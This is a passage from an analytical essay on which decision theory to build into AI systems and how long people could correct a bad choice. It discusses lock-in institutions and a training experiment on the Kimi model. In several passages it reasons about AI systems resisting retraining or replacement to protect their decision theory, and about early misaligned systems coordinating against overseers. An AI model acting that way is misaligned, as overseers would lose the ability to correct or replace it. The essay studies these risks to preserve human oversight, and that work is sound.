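The third premise is true by construction for the agents in the theorems, which calculate the expected utility of a rewrite as they do for any other act. Language models don't work this way. A good argument or a different prompt can change a model's answer, and a model may approve a change because its developers want it, without evaluating how the change would affect its decisions in Newcomb's problem.

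One commenter on the Kimi experiment wondered whether the model would return to its earlier views if someone told it how training had changed them, since it might decide that the training was an illegitimate influence. A model that reasoned this way would be judging its decision theory by a standard that was not a decision theory, which the third premise rules out. Nobody has reported what happens after telling the model this.

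Developers might also teach a system to consider every decision from their point of view. This resembles UDT, except that the system would start from the developers' perspective instead of its own prior. It would then inherit its developers' views on predictions and commitments, including their mistakes.

Abram Demski has pointed out that an agent can't learn from experience whether a *permanent* self-modification was good. To learn by trial and error, an agent must be able to try something, see how it goes and do something else next time, which a permanent rewrite prevents. The successor may have plenty of experience, but it will interpret that experience by its new standard, so it may not notice that its decision theory is bad. Son-of-CDT, for example, can lose $100 million to a blackmailer and conclude that it chose correctly.

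An agent could learn from other agents' rewrites, or from trial rewrites that someone else can reverse. It would still have to judge the results by its current decision theory, so experience helps most with changes that are mistakes under both the old and new theories, such as a rewrite that makes the agent lose the ability to add.

### How long could people correct a mistake?

People can undo a bad choice by retraining or replacing the system. Both are much easier if the system doesn't try to stop people from changing it or switching it off.

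A system's decision theory can affect how willing it is to let developers change that theory. Suppose developers offer to turn Son-of-CDT into an LDT agent. If early and late scans are equally likely, Son-of-CDT values its exception for early scans at $500, so it should agree if it values its developers' approval at slightly more than that. But if it expects Retro Blackmail, it may think that becoming an LDT agent would cost it $50 million. A fully updateless agent could object more stubbornly, because its reason for keeping its prior doesn't weaken as evidence against that prior accumulates.

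Retraining also requires developers to notice the mistake. CDT and LDT agents behave alike in most situations, so ordinary tests may not reveal which one the developers have built. Soares and Fallenstein give an example of a system that worked very differently from what its designers expected. In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillating circuit. The circuit used the tracks on its board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers instead of generating its own oscillation.

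Developers can no longer retrain a system once copies of it run on computers they don't control. They can still build a better system to replace it, unless the old system or its owners have enough power to prevent that.

In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI describes how an institution could make itself nearly impossible to change. It relies on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person:

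1. The founders write a constitution and build an AGI whose goal is to enforce it.
2. They give the AGI the power to do so.
3. They store copies of it in many places, so that no accident can destroy them all.
4. They reload the original from time to time, to check that later versions haven't drifted from its goals.

The argument is about values, but its last step could also preserve a decision theory. If the original followed Son-of-CDT or had a poor prior, it would treat an improvement as drift and reverse it. The institution would then satisfy the third and fourth premises even if its individual AI systems often changed their views.

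Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that an institution that uses AI systems to uphold its principles could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Digital error correction would keep its records intact, and a majority vote among many copies would remove random changes. The institution could shield its AI systems from any arguments that still led them to doubt its principles. In the extreme case, it could halt all progress in philosophy, including decision theory.

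Forethought claims that this would be feasible, not that it is likely. The founders would have to know how to give an AGI the goals they intend, which nobody can yet do reliably. The institution would also need enough economic and military power to suppress rivals. One reader of the later piece asked what would happen if several such institutions had conflicting values, since competition might then select among them much as evolution does. That seems a fair objection to the idea that the whole future would be settled, but competition wouldn't necessarily favour the decision theory that people would endorse on reflection.

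Forethought also allows that institutions which keep doing philosophy might all end up behaving in much the same way. One possible reason is that distant agents who reason alike might cooperate, as in Oesterheld's example of the agents who care about suffering and art. But whether an institution cooperates for this reason depends on the decision theory it already has. An agent that follows son-of-CDT ignores correlations with agents it can't affect, so an institution that started from CDT could reflect forever and still not cooperate with them.

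There may be little time to correct an early choice of decision theory. Forethought estimates a more than one-in-three chance that an intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration of progress driven by AI, will begin within ten years. If that happens, AI systems could become able to resist correction before anyone has settled which decision theory they should have.

### Can people leave the question to later AI systems?

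Soares and Fallenstein argue against leaving decision theory to the AI, on the grounds that a system improves its decisions only by the standard it starts with. But they also consider an indirect approach, in which designers build a system to work out which decision theory people would have wanted with more time to think, and to use that answer instead of its own judgement.

Leaving the choice of decision theory to the AI system appears to raise two difficulties. First, designers must already trust the system to choose well, and it's not clear that anyone understands decision theory well enough to justify even that much trust. Second, the system needs some way to make decisions in the meantime. Even causal decision theory (CDT) isn't ready to use as it stands, because someone has to specify which part of the world counts as the agent's act. The agent is physically a collection of transistors,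 and thinking about one option for longer than another might make them overheat.

One reason to wait anyway is that the stakes may be low. A sceptic of this research put the chance of a good outcome above 99% if people build a superintelligent CDT agent that shares their goals. Such an agent would handle most predictors well once it had rewritten itself, and would presumably listen if people asked it to change. The estimate seems high, since a blackmailer might hold the agent's original code and the agent might miss gains from cooperating with distant agents. But a system with good goals and a mediocre decision theory is much less worrying than one with bad goals.

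Nobody knows which decision theory to install. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, observes that 57 years of debate haven't produced a consensus on Newcomb's problem. He argues that predictors good enough for EDT to recommend one-boxing are feasible, and that it is rational to take both boxes when facing them. If he is right, designers who build in LDT today, which also recommends one-boxing, are making a mistake. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai thinks people are still very far from knowing what decision theory and values consist of, so the most important thing now is to preserve "normative option value".

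AI systems may also become better than people at this kind of philosophy. The Conceptual Reasoning Index exists partly because its developers hope AI will help with questions that experiments can't settle. It includes DTBench and also tests whether models give consistent opinions and whether they rate arguments, including ones about decision theory, as experts do. Scores had risen steadily since late 2024, and in August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6, compared with an estimated maximum of about 91.

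This gives some support to waiting, but the 98% score on DTBench doesn't show that Fable 5 could choose a decision theory for us. A student can correctly say what CDT and EDT each recommend without knowing which is right. Rating arguments is closer to what delegation would require, and the best models still do much worse than the experts at that.

Commercial pressure might also solve part of the problem. Companies want their AI systems to work well together, so they have a reason to remove habits that make copies of a model fight each other. One reply in the discussion of the Kimi experiment was that Son-of-CDT would satisfy all these commercial incentives, because it cooperates with copies made after its rewrite and no company loses money if it ignores distant civilisations. The response was that training a model to cooperate with its copies might push it all the way to EDT or LDT, since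 those are the main cooperative alternatives it has already learned. The Kimi result makes this plausible, because a habit learned in one game spread to the model's abstract opinions.

Waiting is risky, however. Early AI systems might enter commitment races before anyone has better advice for them, and skill at other tasks doesn't guarantee that they would handle these races well. People could also make bad commitments on behalf of AI systems. Studying the problem now would at least help developers recognise dangerous commitments, even if AI systems do most of the later work. Paul Christiano has defended alignment research in general on similar grounds.

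Some useful agreements are possible only while people remain uncertain. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) imagines that the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining complete dominance through AI. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Suppose each country cares about the order of magnitude of what it controls, so that going from 1 unit to 100 matters as much as going from 100 to 10,000. The gamble is then worth the same to each as a guaranteed

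√(10,000 × 1) = 100 units.

An agreement to split the resources would give each country 5,000. But once one country knows it will win, it has no selfish reason to agree.

A deal that governments make before they know which of them will win is close to a counterfactual mugging. CDT negotiators could sign early, but they would need a way to enforce the deal after the winner became clear. An updateless winner whose prior dated from before the outcome would want to honour the deal even without enforcement, provided the other side could have predicted this. Forethought suggests having the deal enforced by AI systems built to uphold its terms even against their makers' interests. That would protect the deal, but it would also be another early choice that would be hard to undo.

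So it seems reasonable to postpone choosing a complete theory, but not every decision that depends on it. Without first settling Newcomb's problem, developers can test how systems behave in cases where they are confident of the right answer, such as refusing to harm a copy for a small gain, and can tell systems to consult people before acting on unusual arguments about prediction or commitment.

### What would each design leave fixed?

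Any system needs a way to decide whether to accept a change, so a designer has to fix something in place. The options differ in what they fix and who could later correct it.

| Design | What stays fixed if nobody intervenes | Who could correct a mistake in it |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | The causal standpoint and knowledge of the first rewrite | Someone outside the system |
| Full updatelessness | The original prior, including early guesses about mathematics | Someone outside the system |
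| Open-minded updatelessness | The starting point and the principles for setting priors | The system, if the mistake was an overlooked possibility or one it recognises on reflection |
| Deference to later human judgement | Whose judgement counts, and how the system consults it | The people it defers to, for as long as they can |

CDT might make it harder for early systems that turn out to have bad goals to coordinate against their overseers, because each would give no weight to the fact that the others reason as it does. The Kimi experiment's write-up mentions this benefit, but also warns that CDT agents may be more likely to fight each other and may overlook ways to avoid the worst outcomes. Anyone who chose CDT for this benefit would also have to stop the system from rewriting itself, because otherwise it would soon become Son-of-CDT and cooperate with its later copies.

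Full updatelessness is the riskiest choice if the designer has any doubts about the prior. It protects the system from bullying and makes its promises reliable, but the system keeps judging its policies by the beliefs it started with, even if they are wrong. An open-minded design can repair more of its own mistakes, but it needs good principles for doing so, and nobody has yet built such a system or shown how to specify those principles.

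Deferring to people leaves the most room to change an AI system's decision theory later. The system could use an ordinary theory for everyday decisions and let people replace it when they learn more. In Forethought's terms, its decision theory would be stable in the face of everything except certain people's decisions. But a system that merely follows causal decision theory may have a reason to protect that theory if it expects people to replace it with logical decision theory. To prevent this, designers would have to give the system the goal of acting on people's considered judgement, or keep it from making permanent changes to itself.

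People would also have to decide who gives the judgement. Forethought's 2026 article describes deals in which a future AI model settles an open moral question, and notes that the parties would also negotiate over which model to use and how to word the prompt. People would negotiate over the judge here too. A panel of today's philosophers would split between one-boxing and two-boxing, and the answer might depend on who picked the panel. The people in charge could also use their authority to end the debate. Forethought's other piece gives the example of a zealot who modifies himself to be certain of his religion forever, and someone could do the same with a decision theory.

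A deferential system has to wait for people to decide, so it will sometimes lose to a rival that commits at once. Its overseers could reduce this disadvantage by approving some narrow commitments in advance. Forethought suggests that agreements between great powers could have expiry dates or cover only certain resources, and the same limits would suit an AI system's commitments. A system that promised to share one kind of resource for ten years could take part in some early deals without committing its successors to the decision theory that made those deals look attractive.
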